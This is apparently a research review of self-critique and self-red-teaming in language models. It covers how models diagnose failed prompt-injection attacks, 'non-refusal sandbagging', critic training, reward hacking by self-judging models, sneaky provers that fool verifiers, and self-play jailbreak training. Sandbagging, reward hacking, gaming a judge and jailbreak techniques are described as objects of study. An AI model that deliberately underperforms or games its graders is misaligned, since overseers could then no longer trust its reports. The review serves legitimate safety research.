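| Claude Opus 4.7 | Indirect | 31% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | Direct | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | Indirect | 82% | 67% |

The loss was 6 to 17 points, good evidence that the reasoning made the diagnosis more useful. But in the main test, the same GPT-5.1 agent with its reasoning intact scored 85.5% on direct attacks and 66.1% on indirect ones. The two tests must have differed in some way that Kang and colleagues don't explain.

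Their title calls the target "its own best critic", but the separate critic was the same model, so the advantage must come from what the session contains. A separate critic that received the whole session, including the reasoning, might do just as well, but nobody tested this. Developers sometimes withhold a model's reasoning, so it isn't always possible to give a critic the whole session. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had full access to the reasoning of Anthropic's models but not to that of GPT-5.

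A shared conversation can make a model more lenient when it rates its own actions, but here it improved the diagnosis. One likely reason is that the target had nothing to excuse. The attack had failed, so the target was explaining something it had done right, and a program had already determined whether the attack succeeded.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. On direct attacks, the success rate rose by 1.0 point for the Gemini agent and by 5.7 and 9.8 points for the two GPT-5.1 agents. For the average gain to be the reported 2.9 points, Gemini would have to account for about 60% of the tasks. But Gemini's success rate was so low that this weighting would put the overall rate with a separate critic below 58%, while the reported rate is 73.1%. For direct attacks on customer records, the summary reports a gain of 8.5 points, but a simple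 average of the detailed results across the nine categories and three agents falls from 54.2% to 52.6% when the target makes the diagnosis.

The largest reported gain, from 44.4% to 66.7%, was for direct attacks on office workflows. Those percentages equal four ninths and six ninths, so they could come from as few as nine tasks. The detailed workflow results can't confirm this because every figure in them matches the telecom results. Kang and colleagues don't report the number of tasks, the number of attempts allowed, whether they repeated the runs, or any measure of uncertainty. The success rate rose for all three agents under both kinds of attack, so the target's diagnosis probably does help, but 5.9 points is a rough estimate of the gain.

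### Refusal explains only part of the drop

Asking the target model to also write the next attack lowered the overall success rate from 63.2% to 46.2% and raised the share of tasks with a refusal from 13.9% to 47.8%. The model probably refused because of the attack's purpose.

The results for individual agents don't fit that explanation well. The next table shows the success rates of attacks written by a separate attacker and of attacks written by the target itself. The target made the diagnosis in both cases. OpenAI Agents SDK, OpenClaw and Google ADK are software frameworks that connect a model to its tools.

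| Agent | Tasks with a refusal when the target writes the attack | Direct: separate attacker / target | Indirect: separate attacker / target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 3.6% | 85.5% / 60.6% | 66.1% / 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 84.0% | 86.2% / 56.7% | 61.4% / 42.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 71–80% | 43.5% / 38.1% | 43.0% / 41.3% |

With the OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.1 refused on only 3.6% of tasks, so refusals could explain at most 3.6 points of the drop in its success rate, which was more than 20 points. With OpenClaw, it refused on 84% of tasks, but its success rate fell by a similar amount.

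A refusal didn't always end the attack. With OpenClaw, attacks succeeded on at least 42.7% of tasks, so at least a quarter of all tasks must have included both a refusal and a success. The refusal rate therefore overstates the share of tasks that the attacker lost. Kang and colleagues don't state how they identified refusals.

Gemini refused on 71% to 80% of tasks in all three arrangements, so using a separate session didn't solve the problem for that model. Having the target write the attacks did little to hurt Gemini's performance. On indirect attacks, Gemini did much better when the target filled both roles (41.3%) than when separate sessions filled both (26.8%).

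### Is the rest sandbagging?

Kang and colleagues describe a second kind of failure, "non-refusal sandbagging", in which the target writes what looks like a new attack but weakens or omits the strategy in its own diagnosis. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability without openly refusing, but many researchers also use the word to imply intent. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, defines it as deliberate underperformance and includes holding back effort on security reviews.

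Models in earlier experiments had a reason to fail. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one experiment in which researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information. In another, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly, and it mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning. Kang and colleagues gave no such instruction or incentive, and they report no reasoning in which a model plans to write a weak attack. They therefore say only that the results are consistent with sandbagging.

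Lack of ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same model wrote more successful attacks in a separate session. But that session was set up for attacking and kept a record of earlier attempts and their outcomes, and Kang and colleagues don't describe giving the target a similar record. The target's session was also full of material from its ordinary task, which may have distracted it. A fairer test would give both sessions the same record and ask them to improve a harmless prompt as well. If the target did just as badly on the harmless prompt, the purpose of the attack could not be the cause.

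Even if the purpose is the cause, the model isn't necessarily protecting itself, because models trained for safety often refuse to attack other models too. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B as an attacker against three smaller models. It produced usable attacks for only 16% to 21% of 100 harmful goals, and most of those attacks were weak.

Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, asked models to help with simulated AI safety research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused. Overall, they refused about equally often whether the research concerned the model itself or a different one, and the aim of the research affected refusals much more. Souly and colleagues also looked for deliberately poor work and found no confirmed cases, although a model that suspected a test might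 have behaved differently. Helping with safety research is a different task from writing attacks, but these results give little support to the idea that models refuse mainly to protect themselves.

### The newer model was a better attacker

Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 on a selected subset of tasks.

| Diagnosis | Next attack | OpenAI Agents SDK, direct | OpenAI Agents SDK, indirect | OpenClaw, direct | OpenClaw, indirect |
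|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 56.0% | 37.8% | 57.4% | 41.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 63.0% | 42.8% | 64.7% | 52.6% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 59.3% | 36.2% | 62.3% | 42.0% |

The best arrangement was again to have the target diagnose and a separate session attack. Kang and colleagues say that the ordering from the main test carried over, but only first place stayed the same. When GPT-5.5 did both jobs in the target's session, it slightly beat the all-separate arrangement on direct attacks in both frameworks, and beat it by 0.7 points on indirect attacks with OpenClaw. Differences this small could be due to chance.

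The drop from having the target write its own attacks was also much smaller for GPT-5.5, at 2.4 to 10.6 points, compared with 18.7 to 29.5 points for GPT-5.1 in the same two frameworks. GPT-5.5 may be more willing to attack itself, or the selected tasks may have suited it better. Kang and colleagues give no refusal rates for this test, so we can't tell which. Either way, being a poor proposer seems specific to particular models and frameworks rather than a general limit on language models.

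### A reluctant attacker makes the target look safer

Many red-teaming tests use one model to attack another, or a model to attack itself, and treat a low success rate as a sign of a robust target. That is a mistake if the attacker isn't really trying. Suppose the attacker makes a serious attempt on a share s of the tasks, and a share v of those attempts succeed. The measured success rate is then

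s × v.

If serious attacks succeed 80% of the time but the attacker makes them on only half of the tasks, the measured success rate is 40%. Another target that stopped half of all serious attacks would score worse, at 50%, if its attacker made one on every task.

Rahman and colleagues found that this effect can be large. Llama 3.3 70B produced a usable attack on the small model Llama 3.2 1B for 16% of the goals, so its success rate could not exceed 16%. Qwen3 attackers, which did not refuse, succeeded on 84% of the same goals against the same target.

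The same problem can distort comparisons between generations of models. UK AISI's later test, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview almost never refused to help with safety research. If newer models have also become more willing to write attacks, they could appear less robust in a self-attack test just because they cooperate more when asked to attack themselves.

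Refusals can obscure differences in attacking ability, so Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the tendency to refuse from 22 models before testing them as attackers. Among the altered models, those with more general ability were also better attackers. This approach requires access to a model's weights and produces a model without its safeguards. A simpler precaution is to report the attacker's refusals separately and to try several attackers on each target. Weak attacks are harder to spot than refusals, but researchers can give the same diagnosis to a separate session and see whether it produces a stronger attack.

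Even the 63.2% doesn't estimate how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues built their benchmark from attacks that had already succeeded within ten rounds against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1. A real attacker may also be unable to question the target. Someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox can't open the victim's session and ask why the agent ignored it, although they could practise on their own copy of the agent. A developer has an advantage over many outsiders in finding weaknesses first, because they can question the target after every failed attack.

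## Can training make a model a better critic of its own answers?

Kang and colleagues tested models as released. Developers can also reward good criticism during post-training. This has worked well in mathematics and code, where an answer key, tests or an expert can show whether a criticism is right. On open-ended tasks it has worked less well, or its effect has been harder to measure. The methods differ mainly in what they reward, and most rewards have a loophole that a model can learn to exploit.

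### Imitating human critics

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a paper from OpenAI, fine-tuned a model to imitate critiques that people had written of its summaries of stories and articles. Human evaluators who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. When someone had written a summary to be misleading, evaluators found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The help didn't make them much more likely to accept bad criticisms, since the summary's writer accepted 71% of their criticisms as valid with help and 73% without.

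Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But the critiques didn't capture everything behind the model's overall judgement. Choosing the better of two summaries by that judgement gave better results than choosing by the severity of the critiques, and this gap did not shrink as the models grew. On addition problems and a reading test, choosing by critiques gave better results. The gap on summaries doesn't prove that the model knew of a specific flaw and failed to state it. It might, for example, recognise the style of a careless writer without knowing what that writer got wrong.

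Imitation also gives a model little reason to report flaws that the human critics missed. Reinforcement learning can, if someone finds the right reward.

### Missed flaws and invented flaws

Suppose a critic earns 1 point for each real flaw it reports and loses c points for each one it invents. If it thinks a suspected flaw is real with probability p, reporting it pays on average when

p − (1 − p) × c > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c).

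If c, the penalty for a false criticism, is 0, the critic does best by reporting every possible flaw. If c is 4, it should report a flaw only when it is more than 80% sure, and it will miss many real ones. The right value depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do, and a security team would usually want a low c. Someone also has to tell real flaws from invented ones during training, which can be hard when a false criticism is obscure and confidently stated.

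Rewarding the critic for correctly judging whether the whole answer is right avoids counting flaws. But if 90% of the training answers are right, a critic that approves everything is rewarded 90% of the time. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that critics trained on an unbalanced mix of right and wrong answers learned to exploit the reward, and that using equal numbers of each solved the problem.

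In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic on code with planted bugs, which made real flaws easier to recognise. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning used its predictions to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good when they had no known bug to look for.

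CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. In one example that comes close to adversarial reasoning, CriticGPT reviewed a function ChatGPT had written that was supposed to open files only inside a safe folder. The function checked only how the file's path began, and CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around this with a folder whose name began the same way.

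CriticGPT still invented bugs, and longer critiques contained more real bugs and more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues therefore made the balance adjustable. Their software generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's rating + k × number of passages criticised.

Raising k has much the same effect as lowering c. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone and were about as thorough. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between thoroughness and invented problems would be best for training other models. They also caution that planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally.

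### Why copying corrections fails

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that review their own answers without outside help. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer a competition maths problem, then told it to look for a possible error and answer again, without revealing whether its first answer was right. The table compares several kinds of training, including their method, SCoRe.

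| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

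Models trained by imitation tended to leave their answers unchanged, and in the fourth row the second answer was never better or worse than the first. The training examples also contained the original model's mistakes, and training changes which mistakes a model makes. As training continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its new ones. The same thing happened with code. After imitation training, a model could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%, but reviewing its own programs lowered its score from 56.1% to 54.3%.

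Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model practises on its own latest answers. However, a model can earn full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, and that is what ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to do. SCoRe makes this less attractive in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would write. The next stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of

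α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, for example, fixing a wrong answer earns a bonus of 2, breaking a right one costs 2, and leaving the result unchanged earns nothing.

The model could exploit this bonus too, by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 points, while two right answers earn only 2. There is little sign that the model did this, because its first answers became more accurate in the maths experiment. On a programming test, first-answer accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%, but second-answer accuracy reached 64.6%.

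SCoRe trains a model to write a better second answer without explaining what was wrong with the first. A user who wants to know what the flaw was also needs a critique.

### Rewarding the verdict and the advice

One way to train a critic is to reward it when its advice leads to a better answer. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this for programming contest problems. Without a critic, the model solved 7.88% of the problems. It solved 11.76% after one round of critique and revision, and 15.15% after three. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one it had trained with.

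Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that such rewards teach a critic to give helpful advice but not to judge answers well. One model answered a maths question, a critic built from the same base model commented, and the first model revised its answer. Rewarding the critic whenever the revised answer was right made it too cautious, so it preserved right answers but left many wrong ones uncorrected. Xi and colleagues then gave the critic 1 point for a corrected answer and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. This critic fixed more errors but also led the first model to abandon more right answers. The first reward made the critic better at judging right answers and worse at judging wrong ones, and the second did the reverse.

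Their solution is to train judgement first. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward only when its verdict on the original answer is correct. In the second, its reward is

(1 if the revised answer is right) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict was correct),

with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The table gives the results for a model with 7 billion weights on competition maths problems.

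| Critic | Final answers right | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Trained by imitation | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Rewarded only for better revisions | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The gain was much smaller on a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, from 63.4% to 65.8%.

Later work has extended the idea. *ReCrit* (2026) trains models to answer science questions and then respond to criticism. It rewards useful corrections and penalises a model for abandoning a right answer when the criticism is unfounded. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains the critic alongside the model that writes the code, so that the critic learns to spot that model's current mistakes. This addresses the mismatch that Kumar and colleagues found.

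### Checking that the flaws are real

A critic can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, faced this problem when they trained a model to check mathematical proofs. Experts scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with small gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's basic reward is

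1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier that gives a flawed proof 0 gets full reward even if the flaw it describes does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, on experts' grades of the verifier's analyses. The meta-verifier grades whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by that grade, so inventing flaws lowers the reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. However, quality was measured by the meta-verifier itself, so these figures may overstate the improvement.

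The model that writes the proofs had a different weakness. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, much like the untrained models that judge their own work leniently. Shao and colleagues made honest assessment part of its reward. If the reply follows the required format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

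Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score that the model gives itself, and m is the grade for its self-assessment, from 0 to 1. These examples assume a grade of 1 for an accurate self-assessment and 0 for a false one:

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Accurate | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| Sound | Invents a fatal flaw | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
| Small gap | Reports the gap | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
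| Small gap | Claims the proof is sound | 0.38 + 0 = 0.38 |
| Fatally flawed | Admits it | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Claims the proof is sound | 0 + 0 = 0 |

For any given proof, the reward is highest when the model assesses it accurately. If the model finds a gap, fixing it before finishing raises the reward from 0.62 to 1.00.

The reward weights matter too, because if honesty were rewarded more than quality, the model could score higher by writing proofs with obvious flaws and admitting them. *V1* (2026), which trains one model to write and compare solutions, warns of a similar failure. If the model practises comparing pairs of wrong solutions, it may learn to write empty ones because they are easy to mark as wrong.

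As the proofs improve, their flaws get harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples to learn from. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues produced these examples without human graders. The system analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any reported flaws. If it confirmed none, the system labelled the proof as sound. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but a proof with a flaw that every analysis missed would have entered the training data labelled as sound.

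The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's grades. They required a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real flaws in its attempt. The experiments don't include the same model trained without the honesty reward, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed.

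*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also uses a meta-verifier to reward a proof checker, and accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all approve it. This gave an F1 score of 82.1, well above that of GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. Such a strict rule works only if the checker rarely invents flaws, because each additional check is another chance to reject a correct proof.

### Rewarding honest confessions

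OpenAI's "confessions" method separates honesty from performance more completely. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confession after the main answer and rewarded honesty separately from the task, so a model that took a forbidden shortcut loses no task reward by admitting it. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour, but that doesn't rule out false confessions. A shortcut that the task's grader misses also still earns the task reward.

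*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains honesty with simple quiz questions. The model gives a right or wrong answer to a question it can answer, and learns to reply truthfully when the user asks whether the answer was correct. According to *Split Personality Training*, models trained this way also became more likely to admit hidden objectives, which suggests that the habit can carry over to quite different situations. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that stay switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't make the main answers worse.

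*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that self-critique can't supply missing knowledge. A model that wrongly judges its download function to be safe won't report a flaw in it.

### What happens when a model marks its own work

The successful methods so far all use outside evidence, such as answer keys, tests or expert grades. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested letting a model supply its own reward. Each request had several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points and mentioning Paris. The model answered, checked its answer against a list of the requirements, and earned a reward for each one it judged satisfied.

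A model whose reward comes from grading its own answers can raise that reward by writing better answers or by grading more generously, and training rewards either one. In one experiment, the model's score on IFEval, an automatically graded test of instruction-following, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1% after 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this failure "always-yes collapse" because the judge drifts towards approving everything.

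They counter it in three ways. The model practises judging examples with known labels. It practises judging its own recent answers when repeated judgements of them mostly agree. A penalty discourages "yes" votes on items from answers that failed the checklist as a whole. With all three, and eight votes on each item, the score rose to 77.0%.

An outside judge worked much better:

| Judge during training | IFEval score | Training steps |
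|---|---|---|
| The model itself, with no safeguards | 55.1% | 400 |
| A frozen copy of the original model | 73.8% | 200 |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 77.0% | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model | 84.0% | 200 |

The comparison is rough because the numbers of steps differ, but the model learned almost nothing from the frozen copy, even though the copy's standards could not fall. A judge has to be stable and also accurate enough for the model to learn from it.

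### Errors that the critic cannot see

Even an honest and stable critic misses some kinds of error. If a model earns a reward whenever its critic finds no flaw, it may learn to make those errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses this problem for an imperfect checker that stays fixed. Each wrong answer that the checker accepts earns a reward, so training makes such answers more common, and the average reward can rise while real performance falls. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a test for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to write overcomplicated output that confused the model judging it. Adding a check on the output's style stopped this.

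Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, deliberately caused the problem. A large model, the prover, solved school maths problems in one of two roles. It earned a reward for convincing a much smaller verifier, with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and wrong ones in the "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from both roles, which makes the method similar to the attacker-defender games that other researchers use to train safer models.

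The sneaky prover kept producing convincing errors, but needed more training to do so in later rounds. Its errors also became subtler. Early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while one later solution had a single mistake, in turning a sentence into an equation. People with limited time got worse at spotting its errors over the rounds, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. They got better and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

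Larger verifiers were harder to fool, up to a point. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, some new attacks still worked until the fourth round of retraining. With a hundredth, no new attacks worked after the initial round within the limit of 8,000 training steps. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust at all. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. If they are right, this is a problem for self-critique, where the prover and verifier are the same model.

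DeepSeekMath-V2 gives some reason for optimism, since its proof writer and verifier have the same origins and human experts confirmed many of its best proofs. But those proofs had been checked far more than an ordinary answer would be. The experts also graded only the highest-scoring proofs, so their grades don't measure how often a flawed proof passed the verifier in training.

Learning to write checkable solutions also lowered accuracy in the prover-verifier game. The helpful prover reached about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. Accuracy was 57.0% before the rewriting and 56.9% after, while their version of the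 original game reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee point out that their version gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

### From mathematics to open-ended work

The best evidence that critique training carries over to other tasks comes from CriticGPT, which was trained mainly on code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had rated flawless, mostly on topics other than code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people rechecked the answer with the help of its critique, and in 24% of cases they lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite even because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, although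 finding suspicious answers is part of a critic's task.

Results are also encouraging for web pages, which a program can partly test by running them. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a model scored 38.9% on one benchmark with help from a critic trained first to give accurate verdicts and then to give useful advice. It scored 33.2% with a critic trained only to give accurate verdicts.

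Medical and scientific questions often have no single right answer, so researchers have a model judge each response against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much of the apparent improvement was real. Even with a strong judge, which agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the criteria that the judge newly credited during training for medical questions, and 19% to 28% for scientific ones. This share did not grow as training went on, so most of the improvement was probably real, but responses still received some undeserved credit even with a better judge.

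Judging an answer against separate criteria is more reliable than judging it as a whole. In Dash and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-120B recognised only 55% of fully correct answers when it judged each answer as a whole, but 86% of satisfied requirements when it judged each requirement separately. It was about equally good at rejecting failures either way. The quality of the checklist also mattered. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the trained model scored 81.0% on IFEval with checklists it had written itself, 84.0% with checklists written by a stronger model, and 86.6% with checklists that listed exactly the right requirements.

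Security work also depends on what the checklist covers. If the checklist for the file service omits the ownership check, the faulty download function gets a full score, and training on that reward would teach the model to keep writing it.

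## Can one model be trained as both attacker and defender?

A checklist covers only the failures that its writer thought of. Self-play offers a way to find others. One role searches for failures, the other learns to avoid them, and each gets harder practice as its opponent improves. Most of this research concerns jailbreaks, where the attacker targets the model's own behaviour rather than a program or a proof.

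A single model can play both roles, and models trained this way resist jailbreaks better. It is much less clear whether the two roles should share one set of weights, because the studies that compare shared with separate weights also changed other things.

### How Self-RedTeam works

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced Self-RedTeam, which two of the newer methods use as their main point of comparison. Each round of training has five steps:

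1. The software picks a seed prompt, which is a plain request. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful. The other half only resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.
2. In the attacker role, the model reasons privately and rewrites the seed. It tries to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious.
3. In the defender role, the same model sees only the rewritten request. It also reasons privately, then responds.
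4. A separate judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.
5. The software turns these labels into rewards for both roles, and the training algorithm updates the one set of weights that they share.

The defender also gets half the seeds in their plain form, so it doesn't practise only on disguised requests. The two roles work in separate sessions, which produced stronger attacks in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

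The defender gains h points if its response is harmless and loses h if it is harmful. It gains another f points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses f for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the same scores with the signs reversed. If h and f are both 1, the rewards are:

| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
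| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game. Outside this game, both roles earn a smaller reward for following the required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless. Without this second reward, the attacker could drift towards one kind of request, leaving the defender without a balanced mix of harmful and harmless ones.

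Training only on the game made the models worse at ordinary conversation. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model won 36.9% of comparisons with GPT-4o before training and 21.0% afterwards. Liu and colleagues therefore added 30,000 examples of the original model's ordinary answers to the training data, which raised the win rate to 38.1%.

### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds.

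The theorem uses a simpler reward than the one in training. An unsafe response earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0, and any other safe response earns between 0 and 1. The attacker again gets the opposite. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe, as the reward model judges it. This includes prompts that the attacker never sends. The proof is short:

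1. Suppose that, at equilibrium, the defender would give an unsafe response to some prompt.
2. The attacker could then send that prompt every time, and the defender would earn −1.
3. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must be at least as good for the attacker, so the defender must already be earning −1.
4. But the defender could refuse everything and earn 0. It can therefore do better by changing its strategy, so this was not an equilibrium after all.

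The proof treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually respond with some randomness. Suppose the response to a prompt is unsafe with probability u, and safe responses earn g. The average reward is then

(1 − u) × g − u.

The argument shows only that this average can't be negative. If safe responses earn 0.5, an equilibrium defender could still respond unsafely to some prompts up to a third of the time.

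The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They try to bring the theorem closer to the real training by treating the additional rewards as rules that limit what each player may do. One rule forbids the defender to refuse harmless requests, but the last step of the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything. Assuming that some permitted defender handles every prompt safely would repair the proof, but then the theorem would assume that a safe and reasonably helpful defender exists.

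### How much the attacker role adds

Liu and colleagues trained five models and compared the results with those of defender-only training, in which the model never plays the attacker. The table gives attack success rates on two collections of disguised harmful requests. Both kinds of training included the examples of ordinary answers.

| Model | WildJailbreak: original | Defender only | Both roles | HarmBench: original | Defender only | Both roles |
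|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 26.5% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 25.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Training in both roles made all four models much safer than they were originally. Its advantage over defender-only training was consistent on WildJailbreak but small or absent on HarmBench. The training seeds also came from WildJailbreak, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity with that dataset.

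The comparison may also overstate the benefit of self-play because the defender-only models apparently never practised on disguised requests. The seeds are all plain requests, and defender-only training doesn't rewrite them. A better test of co-evolution would train the defender on a large fixed set of disguised attacks.

The paper's headline figure, a safety improvement of up to 95%, matches the drop in attack success rate for plain harmful requests to Llama, from 6.3% to 0.3%. Attacks that adapt to the target remained much more successful. X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, succeeded on 88% of 50 harmful goals against the original 7B Qwen model and on 80% after training.

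There is stronger evidence that training against a defender that is also learning produces a better attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 30%. They also calculated an effective number of tactics, which would be 4 if the attacks were spread evenly over four tactics. It was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with self-play. Training against a fixed defender keeps rewarding a tactic that works, but in self-play the defender soon learns to resist it.

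Self-play made the attacks 17.8% more diverse, as measured by how much they differ in meaning. The 2025 version of the paper gave 21.8% and reported a 65.5% improvement over defender-only training on WildJailbreak, much larger than the improvements in the table above.

### Always refusing can be an equilibrium too

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to Self-RedTeam, including that a defender can satisfy the safety theorem and still be useless.

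Suppose a safe answer earns 0.5, a harmful one costs 1 and a refusal earns 0. If the defender's answer to a prompt would be safe with probability p, answering pays on average when

0.5 × p − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 2/3.

Suppose the attacker sends only prompts that even the best available defender would answer safely just 60% of the time. Answering earns the defender 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 on average, while refusing earns 0, so the defender does better to refuse everything. The attacker can't gain by switching prompts either, because a defender that refuses everything earns 0 on any prompt. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

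The opposite extreme is a defender that La Malfa and colleagues call an oracle, which refuses malicious prompts and answers all others safely and as helpfully as possible. An attacker facing an oracle would send only malicious prompts, since any other prompt would earn the defender points. The oracle then also earns 0. The best possible defender and one that refuses everything therefore earn the same reward at equilibrium, because the attacker never sends the prompts on which they differ.

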